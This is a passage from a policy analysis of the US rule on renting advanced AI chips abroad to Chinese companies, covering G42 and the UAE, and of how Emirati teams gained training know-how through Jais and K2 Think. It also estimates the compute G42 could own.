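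The terms of the Abu Dhabi campus give partial protection against Chinese developers renting its chips. Only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers may use the campus's compute, so a Chinese developer cannot sign a contract for a whole building. But cloud providers rent compute to others, and the published terms do not list whom they may serve.

### The May 2025 guidance on training

BIS first addressed remote training directly on May 13, 2025, when it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement, it said a license might be necessary if a seller ships chips to a foreign cloud company that will train a model for a Chinese company, if a cloud company that already has the chips later starts such training, or if an American anywhere in the world helps with it.

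In all three, the license requirement applied only if the seller, the cloud company or the American helper knew, or had reason to know, that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Separate guidance listed warning signs for sellers, such as a data center that could not show it had enough power, cooling and space for the chips it ordered.

A developer trains a general model first and finds most of its uses afterwards. A model that writes advertisements can also summarize intercepted messages, and its developer may have no military customer when training starts. A cloud company in Abu Dhabi can't be expected to predict whether the developer will find one later. The guidance probably discouraged openly military customers, but it left ordinary commercial developers such as ByteDance free to rent chips.

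### Four months without a limit in the UAE

In the UAE, license conditions had filled much of this gap. Microsoft's license restricted Chinese users, and so did G42's, according to Just Security. These conditions applied until BIS lifted the license requirement for both companies on July 10, 2026.

For a little over four months, until November 19, no specific export rule stopped G42 from renting thousands of chips to a Chinese developer of commercial models. But G42's agreement with Microsoft commits it to checking its customers, and a public scandal about Chinese users would have endangered its approval beyond April 2027. G42 has also had few chips to rent so far. The gap in the rules therefore probably did little harm, although nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

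### How section 744.24 works

BIS announced the rule in mid-November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

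The November 2026 rule requires a company to get a license before shipping advanced chips to any foreign data center if the company has "knowledge" that the data center will supply a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. BIS controls the chips according to how the data center will use them, and did not declare renting itself an export. Wiley describes the rule as narrowing the old opinions on cloud computing, which otherwise remain in effect. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access itself.

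**Who counts as Chinese.** The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. ByteDance's Dubai office therefore counts as Chinese, but an Emirati firm's Shanghai office does not. Data centers and sellers must also look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A minority shareholder in Beijing does not seem to make a customer Chinese, but it gives the data center a reason to ask more questions.

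US export law defines "knowledge" broadly. A seller has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer this awareness if the seller ignored obvious facts or avoided learning them. So Nvidia cannot protect itself by declining to ask who will use a cluster. But a seller that asks sensible questions and is told a convincing lie has probably not broken the rule.

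**Direct and indirect access.** The rule covers computing that a data center supplies "to or for" a Chinese company. It therefore applies to a cloud company in Abu Dhabi that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen and sends the client the trained model, even if the client never logs in.

**Later changes of use.** A data center might buy chips to serve local hospitals, then rent them to ByteDance two years later. The regulations treat this new use as a transfer within the country. BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a second-hand buyer. Some US controls exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, but this one covers controlled chips in a server no matter where the server was built.

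**Existing services.** Data centers that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is a threat to stop selling them chips, a less direct penalty than a fine for breaking the law. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so operators of older sites may challenge them.

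**Recommendation systems.** The rule lets online retailers and social media companies keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the product or video a person sees next. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. The exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, which runs one of the world's largest such systems.

BIS will decide license applications to rent chips case by case. It is stricter when a Chinese company applies to buy the same chips for a site abroad, which it reviews with a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review lets BIS approve harmless customers or demand something in return for an approval.

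### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS defines a large amount of computing as more than 12,000,000 TPP. The number of chips this allows depends on the model of chip:

*number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip.*

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200, or fewer than three full racks |

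The known rentals were well above this threshold. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta come to about seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia to more than 100 times. In Abu Dhabi, a Chinese customer would exceed it by renting about one in 175 of the GB300s that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in 2025.

A cluster just under the threshold is still useful. DeepSeek reported that it needed 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections but about the same TPP. On 760 such chips the training would take

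*2,790,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours,*

or about five months. DeepSeek had 2,048 chips and finished in about two. Its figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, so developing a comparable model from the beginning would take longer.

The best models of 2026 need far more computing power than 760 H100s can provide. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that BIS once used to define the most advanced closed models. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a leading model at one site, but allows it to adapt existing models or train smaller ones.

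It also allows a lot of inference. A one-terabyte model fits on 16 H100s with some room for users' conversations, so 760 H100s could run about 47 copies. A Chinese company could serve many customers in the Gulf this way. BIS may have intended to allow this, since its main stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can rent at one time, but not the total over a year. Renting 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, but renting 750 for two weeks does not, even though that provides slightly more chip-hours. A developer that kept 760 chips busy all year would use about 6.7 million chip-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek reported for V3.

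### Five new countries, and not the UAE

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need the license if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

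The UAE is not on the list. An American cloud company's chips in Malaysia therefore require monthly reports to BIS, while its chips in Abu Dhabi do not. The risk of rentals alone does not easily explain this difference. Malaysia has more documented Chinese customers, but it also had many more advanced chips during the years that reporters investigated. The Emirati exemption rests mainly on a military and diplomatic partnership. A Chinese developer that loses its supplier in Johor may well look for another in a country where operators can still get chips easily.

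The rule has made it less clear whether smaller Emirati buyers need licenses. BIS's wording suggests that companies outside the July list still do. But Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored the older requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the UAE was in only one of those groups and has left it. If unlisted companies no longer need licenses, section 744.24 is now one of the few controls on what they do with their chips.

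### What G42 and its American partners must do

Section 744.24 applies to G42, because the July exemption did not free it from the rules on forbidden uses and users. If G42 plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, a seller that knows about the plan must get a license before shipping the chips. If G42 takes on the customers later, G42 itself must apply for the license. Becoming an American company by April 2027 would not change this, because the rule depends on where the data center is and whom it serves.

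American operators in the UAE appear to have the same duty. The exemption for US companies covers shipments to the five newly listed countries, not large rentals to Chinese customers. Microsoft, like G42, would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to Alibaba.

At Stargate UAE, responsibility for following the rule could be unclear, because G42 probably owns chips that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, and BIS names both owners and operators among those who may have to apply. The operators will know which accounts use the machines, while G42 may know more about who owns a local reseller. The companies could avoid confusion by agreeing in advance who checks each customer and who reports problems to BIS.

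When applying the limit, BIS adds together the computing at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites on one network that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. If G42 spreads the later phases of the campus across several Emirati cities and runs them as one cloud, a Chinese customer with 300 H100s in each of three cities would exceed the limit.

### Shell companies and resellers

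The rule depends on knowing who the customer is. A careful operator starts with the company's registration papers and asks for the names of its owners, up to the ultimate parent company. It compares those names with US blacklists, checks which country the payments come from, and asks for an explanation if the order seems too large for the firm, such as 3,000 chips for a firm with five employees. It repeats the checks during the contract because the customer's ownership can change.

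The company with the suitcases shows how a customer can prepare for such questions. According to The Wall Street Journal, it had set up a Malaysian firm with three local directors, whose parent was an offshore holding company. An operator that checked only the registration would have found a Malaysian customer. If it had also asked who owned the holding company, it might have found the developer, or only a nominee holding the shares on the developer's behalf.

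Resellers make it harder to tell who is using the chips. A cloud company in Abu Dhabi may rent 5,000 chips to a broker in London, which rents some of them to a firm in Singapore, which serves a developer in Hangzhou. The rule covers indirect access, so the Emirati company would need a license if it knew about the developer. It can find out only if its contracts require every reseller to identify its customers and someone occasionally checks the answers. Connections from Chinese internet addresses are a useful clue, but an engineer can route them through a server in another country for a few dollars a month.

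In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a very large model. It did not finish that rule before the Biden administration ended. The November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence" but leaves companies more freedom to decide what that involves.

### Splitting a large order

A developer that wants 7,600 H100s could try to rent 760 from each of ten data centers. If the sites belong to different companies and share no systems, they may not count as linked. The developer could run separate experiments or generate training data on each cluster without connecting them.

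Combining these clusters to train one model is harder, because chips normally exchange results many times a minute and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Researchers have partly solved this problem. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips works alone for several hundred steps before sharing its progress with the others. Ten clusters could complete DeepSeek-V3's training in about 15 days at perfect efficiency, but delays and faults would add some time. It is unclear whether unrelated data centers count as linked when a customer joins them with its own software, and whether their owners would notice.

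The rule is similarly unclear about how the limit applies at a single site. BIS refers in one passage to computing for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters and in another to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, ten Chinese firms could rent 750 H100s each in the same Abu Dhabi hall, and one developer could pose as several of them. If it applies to all Chinese customers together, splitting the chips among customers would not avoid it. The second reading is safer for operators to follow and makes the rule stronger. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and how computing is added up in their comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

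### What an operator can see

Cloud companies usually promise not to look at their customers' data. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) point out in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* that even American cloud companies have limited knowledge of what customers do with their chips. Confidential computing would reduce that knowledge further, because the encryption that could protect OpenAI's weights from G42 could also hide a Chinese developer's work from the company renting it the chips.

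This weakness matters less for the threshold than it may seem, because section 744.24 depends on the customer's nationality and the number of chips it rents, and the operator always knows that number from billing. In this respect, the rule is much easier to obey and enforce than the May 2025 guidance, which depended on the purpose of a model that did not yet exist.

But the exception for recommender systems makes the customer's purpose matter again. A customer could say it will use 5,000 chips to suggest videos and then train a language model on them. The operator would see some differences without reading any data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips at nearly full power for weeks, with constant traffic between them, whereas a recommender that serves the public is busier in the evening than overnight. However, companies also have to train their recommenders, and some newer ones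 use designs similar to those of language models. Power and traffic records could give the operator reason to question the customer, but they would rarely prove what the chips were being used for.

A simpler way for a Chinese company to avoid the rule is to rent chips in the United States. BIS wrote the rule for foreign data centers, and chips that stay in the United States are never exported, so the company would not appear to need a license under section 744.24. However, American operators may be warier of such a customer, and the US government can investigate those operators more easily.

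### Who would catch a violation

BIS has to learn about a forbidden rental before it can act. G42 does not have to send BIS its customer lists, so a rental made by honest mistake or through a convincing shell company could go unnoticed for a long time.

BIS also has to enforce the rule, although it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The officials who must interpret terms such as "linked data centers" may not be the ones who chose them, though the rule's unusual origin does not weaken it legally.

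The penalties could be severe. BIS can blacklist companies, and it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The threat of a lower status should matter particularly in Abu Dhabi, because if US officials found a large hidden Chinese customer at G42, they could reverse the UAE's promotion and refuse to extend G42's exemption. That threat is credible only while Washington is willing to punish a military partner, and it has little effect unless somebody detects the rental.

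### Would it be better to let them rent?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that the United States should cut off every Chinese customer. They argue that Washington benefits when Chinese companies depend on foreign clouds, because a company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less need to buy Huawei's, and its supplier can disconnect it in a crisis. They also worry that a complete ban would split the internet further and weaken America's case for keeping it open. They would still bar Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely or using the chips for military or intelligence work.

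John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, takes the opposite view. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he says that China had exploited such loopholes for years and that America's best chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". On this view, a rented chip helps a Chinese developer as much as one it owns while the contract lasts.

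Moonshot reportedly fears that losing foreign chips would double the time between its releases, which supports both sides. If it is right, Chinese developers depend on those chips, and Washington has something valuable to withhold. But the report also implies that rented chips had already sped up Chinese model development considerably, and ending the rentals would not undo that progress.

The claim that renting keeps Chinese companies visible is weaker. A cloud operator in Malaysia or the UAE could see that a Chinese firm had rented its chips, but before November 2026 it usually had no duty to tell the US government. Reporters discovered the rentals in Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur. This visibility helps Washington only if operators know who their customers are and report them.

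A strict ban would also give developers more reason to buy smuggled chips, which nobody can switch off, a drawback Moolenaar does not mention. With case-by-case licenses, BIS could keep some of the advantages of renting. It could approve a Chinese retailer's customer-service model, require the operator to report the chips in use each month, and refuse a developer that wants to train a rival to the leading American models. Operators would then have a lawful reason to name their Chinese customers, rather than a reason to avoid finding out who they are. BIS has not yet said what it will require of applicants. Its first decisions are likely to concern Southeast Asia, where existing services have until February to apply.

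## Jais and K2 Think: training know-how passed on through joint work

A developer that rents or buys chips still has to know how to train a model on them. The UAE gained much of this know-how before the new campus existed, partly by working with an American company. Jais, a family of Arabic language models, is the joint work of Inception (a G42 company), the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker. Two years after the first Jais, MBZUAI released K2 Think, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and runs on Cerebras chips. The technical papers on these models are unusually detailed, so outsiders can trace some of what the partners learned and from whom.

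### Who built Jais

The first Jais came out in August 2023. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 13 billion weights. Of the paper's 31 authors, 14 worked at MBZUAI, 10 at Inception and 7 at Cerebras.

The Jais developers' main problem was a shortage of Arabic text. They had 72 billion tokens (words and word fragments), including 18 billion they had translated from English. By the usual rule of thumb, that was enough for a model about half the size of the 13-billion-weight Jais. Tests on smaller models suggested adding two parts English for every part Arabic. With this mix, Jais predicted Arabic text better than a 30-billion-weight model trained only on Arabic.

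The team also had to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. If the rate is too high, training can collapse, and if it is too low, the run wastes months of chip time. Trying many values on the full model would have cost too much, so the team tuned a model with 40 million weights and used a published method to transfer the settings to the full model, which was more than 300 times larger.

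Jais was trained on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in California that Cerebras built with G42. Because the machine was in the US, G42 took part in training a large model without importing any chips for it.

*Jais 2* (2026) describes a successor to Jais with 70 billion weights and lists its contributors by role. Five of the six people listed under training and infrastructure worked at Cerebras in 2024, according to the affiliations in an earlier joint paper, *Bilingual Adaptation of Monolingual Foundation Models* (Gosal, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Of the 33 people credited with post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, only one appears among the Cerebras staff on that paper. Some people may have changed employers since, and the list doesn't show who was learning by watching. But Cerebras people still seem to have run most of the main training three years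 after the first Jais.

The hardware may be one reason. On an Nvidia cluster, engineers have to split a large model across many chips, often in several ways at once, and synchronize the chips. Cerebras designed its system to avoid most of this work. That made Jais easier to build, but it probably gave the Emirati partners less practice in a skill they will need for G42's Nvidia chips.

Training know-how includes details as small as the value of one constant. The standard method for adjusting a model's weights during training uses a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. For the first Jais, the team set it to one billionth. While preparing Jais 2, the engineers found that this was large enough to distort the adjustments in some layers, so they made it a million times smaller. A less experienced team might lose weeks to such a fault. The engineers published the fix, along with the 56 experiments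 they used to choose the mix of training data. They also released the weights under a license that allows commercial use.

### What MBZUAI did without Cerebras hardware

MBZUAI is close to G42, whose chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on the university's board, according to AAP's *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models has since trained another model with 70 billion weights, this time on Nvidia H200 chips. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the training run, which used about 12 trillion tokens.

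The team wrote its own software to detect faulty hardware and restart the job. The software also monitored for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Many spikes correct themselves, and returning to a saved copy every time would waste computing, so the software restarted training only if the error stayed high for a stretch of steps and also passed a danger level. It caught one severe spike at about step 464,000 of 1.25 million and went back to the last good copy without waiting for an engineer.

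At least some of the people who did this kind of work had learned from working on Jais. Five of the 14 MBZUAI authors on the first Jais paper are also authors of the K2 Think paper. The K2-V2 team also based several settings on published research by Shane Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras, its American partner, but by then it knew enough to depart from their advice. They recommend lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of training. When the MBZUAI team tried this, the model seemed to stop learning near the end, so the team held the rate at 1 percent of its peak instead.

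The university has also hired experienced people from abroad. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2025 the university opened a laboratory for the institute in Sunnyvale, California, where Cerebras is based. Researchers there can work for an Emirati institution without moving to the Gulf.

### Know-how from China

K2 Think depended more on Chinese work than on American work. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), all at MBZUAI, started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. They first trained it on long worked solutions, as DeepSeek had done for its R1 model. The solutions came from a dataset by a-m-team, which Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) identify in *AM-Thinking-v1* as an internal team at Beike, a Chinese property company.

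The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model tried problems with checkable answers, and training made the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. DeepSeek had invented the algorithm, and ByteDance had developed the software. MBZUAI contributed its own collection of nearly 92,000 problems. Cheng and colleagues published the weights and code and reported what failed. For example, the model got worse when they halved the maximum length of its answers, and it struggled to recover after they lifted the limit.

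China had contributed to the first Jais as well. About 40 percent of the Arabic text the team collected came through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although the academy had drawn partly on public web archives that others had built.

In January 2026, G42, Cerebras and MBZUAI announced K2 Think V2, which builds on K2-V2 and no longer on Qwen, according to MBZUAI (2026). The university calls the model "100% sovereign" in *K2 Think V2* (2026) because its own institute selected all the data. But foreign models generated some of that data. The K2-V2 team used Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to solve problems from a collection of 250 million, and added solutions by DeepSeek-R1. MBZUAI controls how it builds the model but still relies on know-how from the United States and China.

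### Five routes, and what a hosted data center teaches

Engineers in the Gulf can learn to train models in at least five ways. An American-run data center involves only some of them.

| Route | Example | What the host can learn | Does an American-run site involve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint engineering teams | Jais | How to choose data and settings and rescue a failing run | No, unless the companies also build a model together |
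| Hired staff | MBZUAI's recruits from abroad | Whatever they learned in earlier jobs | Not directly, but its staff may later join local firms |
| Vendor support | Cerebras and Condor Galaxy | How to install chips, find faults and spread work across them | Mainly for chips the host runs itself |
| Tuning a US model for a local client | Llama 2 in Arabic | How to prepare data and adapt a model | Possibly, depending on who does the tuning |
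| Operating a site | Khazna's data centers | Power, cooling, repairs and scheduling | Yes, but mostly the building's side of the work |

The Llama 2 project shows how much a client can learn from adapting an American model. Llama 2 broke an average Arabic word into about five tokens, which made Arabic slow and expensive to process. Gosal and colleagues cut this to about 1.4 by doubling the model's vocabulary. They then trained the model on a mix of Arabic and English, and found that one part English to nine parts Arabic was enough to preserve its English ability. Eleven of the paper's 21 authors worked at G42.

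They could do all this because Meta had published the weights. If an Emirati ministry asks OpenAI for its own version of ChatGPT, OpenAI can do the training itself and keep the weights and methods private. The ministry would supply documents and judge the answers, so it would learn much less.

How much support a vendor gives depends on how much it needs the customer. In the first half of 2024, G42 provided 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue, according to the chipmaker's filing for a planned share sale. That dependence gave Cerebras a strong incentive to teach G42 whatever would keep it buying. Nvidia depends far less on G42, but it still wants large customers to succeed with its chips.

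At Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle will operate the machines, Khazna's engineers will learn how to power and cool racks that each draw more than 100 kilowatts, and how to replace parts without shutting down a data hall. That experience is valuable for building more data centers, but it doesn't include choosing training text or dealing with a sudden rise in a model's training loss. If the site is used mainly to answer users' questions, nobody there may train a large model. G42 could easily learn less about training from a sealed site with American operators than from the Jais 2 paper.

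The safeguards that protect model weights also limit this kind of learning, because a technician who can't log in to a server can't study the software on it. The chip deals are most likely to add to Emirati know-how through G42's own share of the chips, because its engineers will have to schedule jobs, trace faults and keep long runs going, with help from vendors at first.

### Does US export law cover training know-how?

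US export rules cover goods and also "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item, whether written in a blueprint or spoken in a conversation. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the rules treat this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. BIS determines that country by the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer who was born in Beijing and is now an Emirati citizen as Emirati. A similar rule applies when someone in the UAE shares controlled US technology with a colleague from a third country.

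Published information is exempt. So is information from fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists normally share and have not agreed to keep secret. Anyone may therefore discuss the Jais and K2 papers with anyone. The exemption does not cover any method that Cerebras taught its partners in confidence and never meant to publish.

However, even a secret training method would rarely need a license. BIS bases most license requirements on a list of controlled items, which includes technology for designing and making advanced chips but not methods of training a language model. The Diffusion Rule's control on closed models covered the finished weights but not the knowledge of how to produce them. Advice on running a cluster comes closer to being controlled, because the list also includes technology for the "use" of some advanced computers. But BIS defines "use" as all six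 of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so a lesson on operation alone does not qualify. BIS also excluded deemed exports from the special license requirements it created for AI chips in 2022 and 2023.

An American company still needs a license to give a blacklisted firm such as Huawei unpublished know-how, even if it isn't on the export control list. The May 2025 policy on AI training also covers Americans who knowingly help train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither restriction covers ordinary advice to G42 on data mixtures or learning rates.

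American companies rely more on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. Investigators can trace copied files, but it is much harder to stop an engineer from remembering a method and using it in the next job, which in many cases is legal.

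The US government could still have used chip licenses to influence who learns what. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) called for "comprehensive personnel vetting" as a condition of every shipment of AI chips to the UAE. Vetting can keep out people with worrying ties, but it doesn't limit what approved staff learn. Since July 2026, BIS has had no license for G42's chips that it could attach such a condition to.

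### Have Emirati partners passed technology to China?

Republican lawmakers warned in July 2024 that chip shipments to the UAE could give China backdoor access to American know-how, according to Adamson. Most of the published evidence for this fear concerns G42's past ties to Chinese companies, and much of it comes from anonymous officials.

Fortune (2023) summarizes a November 2023 New York Times report in which unnamed US officials said that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure. The CIA had also written a classified report on Xiao. According to The Decoder, officials worried that advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. Neither summary describes a case of this happening.

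G42 responded within weeks by promising to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. A G42 representative later told the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although another admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei hardware. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it had pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024). The evidence that G42 removed the equipment is fairly strong, but it doesn't show what G42's engineers had shared with Huawei before then.

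The most serious allegation became public in October 2025. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given China technology to increase the range of air-to-air missiles. Two sources said the technology went to Huawei. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, adds that Huawei allegedly passed it to the Chinese military, but says that G42's involvement remains unconfirmed.

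If this is true, G42 was willing to share militarily useful technology with a Chinese company, which would make the wider fear much more reasonable. But the alleged transfer was unrelated to training language models, and it came before G42 publicly broke with its Chinese suppliers. G42 also had less to lose in 2022, when its access to American chips did not yet depend on licenses.

Emirati contacts with China have continued. Adamson reports that 140 senior Emirati officials traveled to China in February 2025 to discuss investments, including in new technologies. The companies represented included Mubadala, which owns part of G42. Visits like this give people a chance to share know-how, but they are weak evidence that anyone shared it.

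No public evidence shows that an Emirati partner has passed American know-how about training language models to a Chinese company. That is only mildly reassuring, because engineers can share know-how in conversation, with no customs record or missing server rack to reveal it.

### What would a Chinese laboratory still gain?

Chinese developers already know most of what the Emirati teams could teach them. Ji and colleagues at Beike, a company best known for selling and renting homes, started from the same Qwen model as K2 Think. Their model scored 85.3 percent on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 percent. They published their learning rates, batch sizes and rules for filtering data. If an internal team at a property company can do this, DeepSeek and Alibaba probably have little to learn from Jais.

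Readers in China can also learn how Jais works from the published papers, without espionage. Whatever Cerebras taught its partners that ended up in those papers became available in China on the day of publication. *K2-V2* discloses more than most, because MBZUAI released the training data and the record of the whole training run as well as the weights. Publication is legal, and it is probably the main way know-how has passed from these projects to China.

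The more valuable secrets are the ones leading American developers don't publish, such as how they train their newest reasoning models and which expensive experiments failed. The Jais team never had access to these through Cerebras, and OpenAI doesn't need to share them to run a data center in Abu Dhabi. They are more likely to leak when researchers at OpenAI or Google change jobs, wherever the chips are.

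Experience with very large clusters is a more realistic concern. Export controls make it hard for engineers in China to practice on tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. Someone who had kept G42's GB300s running for two years would know which parts fail first and how to keep a long training run going, and some of this never gets into papers. A Chinese employer could use that experience fully only if it had many similar chips, whether smuggled or rented abroad. If it did, hiring a few such engineers could save it months of trial and error. G42's rule against Chinese nationals in its data centers would not stop an engineer of another nationality from taking the job.

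## G42's own chips: what the UAE could build for itself

Engineers need chips to train models, and G42 is now buying its own. The fear is that G42 or the Emirati government will use these lawfully bought chips in ways the US government dislikes, or to build models that compete with American ones. This channel involves no theft and no Chinese customer. How serious the concern is depends partly on how many chips G42 can get.

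### How much computing G42 can own

The Commerce Department approved 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025, and the May 2025 agreement reportedly set aside 100,000 chips a year for the company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) implies almost the same ratio for the B300s at a Meta data center in Los Lunas, New Mexico. Comparing the chips by total processing performance gives a higher ratio, but that measure includes 4-bit arithmetic, which helps less with training.

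| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| G42's license of November 2025 | 35,000 | 87,500 |
| G42's reported share, per year | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| US companies' reported share in the UAE, per year | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Meta's Los Lunas site, October 2026 | 53,100 | 134,000 |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, October 2026 | Several types | 764,000 |

In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, both then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered tens of thousands of chips a manageable risk. They thought that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers, and that more than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. G42's licensed chips come to less than a quarter of the 400,000 threshold, but at its reported yearly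 share, G42 would pass that threshold in the second year.

These benchmarks have quickly become dated. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the Abilene site had grown to about 824 megawatts by early November 2026, which suggests roughly a million H100-equivalents. A site with 400,000 H100-equivalents would now be large but well behind the leaders. If the record kept doubling at that pace, it would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Two years of G42's reported share would then equal about 5 percent of the largest site, or perhaps 10 percent if newer chips were twice as fast.

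However, G42 is no longer limited to 100,000 chips a year, because the July 2026 rule exempts it from licenses and doesn't cap the quantity. To own a million H100-equivalents, it would need about 400,000 GB300s. That would cost around $34 billion, judging by Epoch AI's estimate for Los Lunas, and take a little over a gigawatt of power. Abu Dhabi could afford this, though G42 would have to compete with American companies for the chips.

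Nobody has published how many chips G42 has. Georgia Adamson, now at the Institute for Progress, said in early May 2026 that none of the promised chips had arrived, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). On May 8 the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery, as The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports. He gave no number, and G42's purchases since July are not public. The buildings meant for the first 200 megawatts were finished only in December, so G42 probably has not yet run a large cluster on the campus.

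### What those chips could train

The size of a training run is the total number of operations the chips perform:

*operations = H100-equivalents × 989 trillion per second × share of peak speed × seconds.*

The 35,000 GB300s covered by G42's first license could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed. They would pass 10²⁶, the level at which BIS once planned to control closed models, in about five weeks. The 90-day total is about half the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4, whose training run was among the largest known when the model came out in July 2025.

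Leading developers rarely publish the size of their newest training runs, but the Abilene site could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days with the chips it had in October 2026. That is nearly nine times what G42's licensed chips could do. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not the final training of released models. If G42 divided its chips among customers, experiments and one large model, the model would get far less computing than this calculation assumes.

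Past Emirati runs were much smaller. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for every token. For K2-V2, the MBZUAI model with 70 billion weights and about 12 trillion tokens, this gives

*6 × 70 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations,*

about 1 percent of the estimate for Grok 4. G42's 35,000 chips could repeat that run in less than two days. The new chips would therefore remove a constraint that has held Emirati developers back so far.

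### How good Emirati models are

Emirati models have sometimes ranked high among models with published weights. In September 2023, Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute, led the best-known public ranking of open models. Models from developers elsewhere soon overtook it.

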